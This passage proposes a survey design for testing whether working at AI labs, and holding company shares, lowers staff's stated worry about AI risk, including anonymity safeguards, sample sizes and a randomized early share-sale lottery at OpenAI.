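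Each year it could also ask people what they remember answering the year before, to find out whether they notice their own drift.

Participants could make up a private code, so that the university could link their answers without knowing their names. In a small team, the hiring date and the size of a shareholding could still identify someone. The university would therefore have to keep individual answers secret, even from the labs, and publish results only for large groups.

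With 300 people at labs and 700 elsewhere, the survey should easily detect a 5-point fall in lab staff's average estimate relative to the comparison group. Such a fall would not prove that the job caused the difference, because people who choose labs may have been about to change their minds anyway.

A lottery could isolate the effect of money better than a comparison between two companies. At its next share sale, OpenAI could let a randomly chosen half of its staff sell three months before the rest. If surveys showed that those who could sell early became more worried about AI risk than those who had to wait, their shares had probably been reducing their worry. OpenAI might not want to know the result, and its lawyers might not want a record of the survey answers because staff could one day be shareholders in a listed company.
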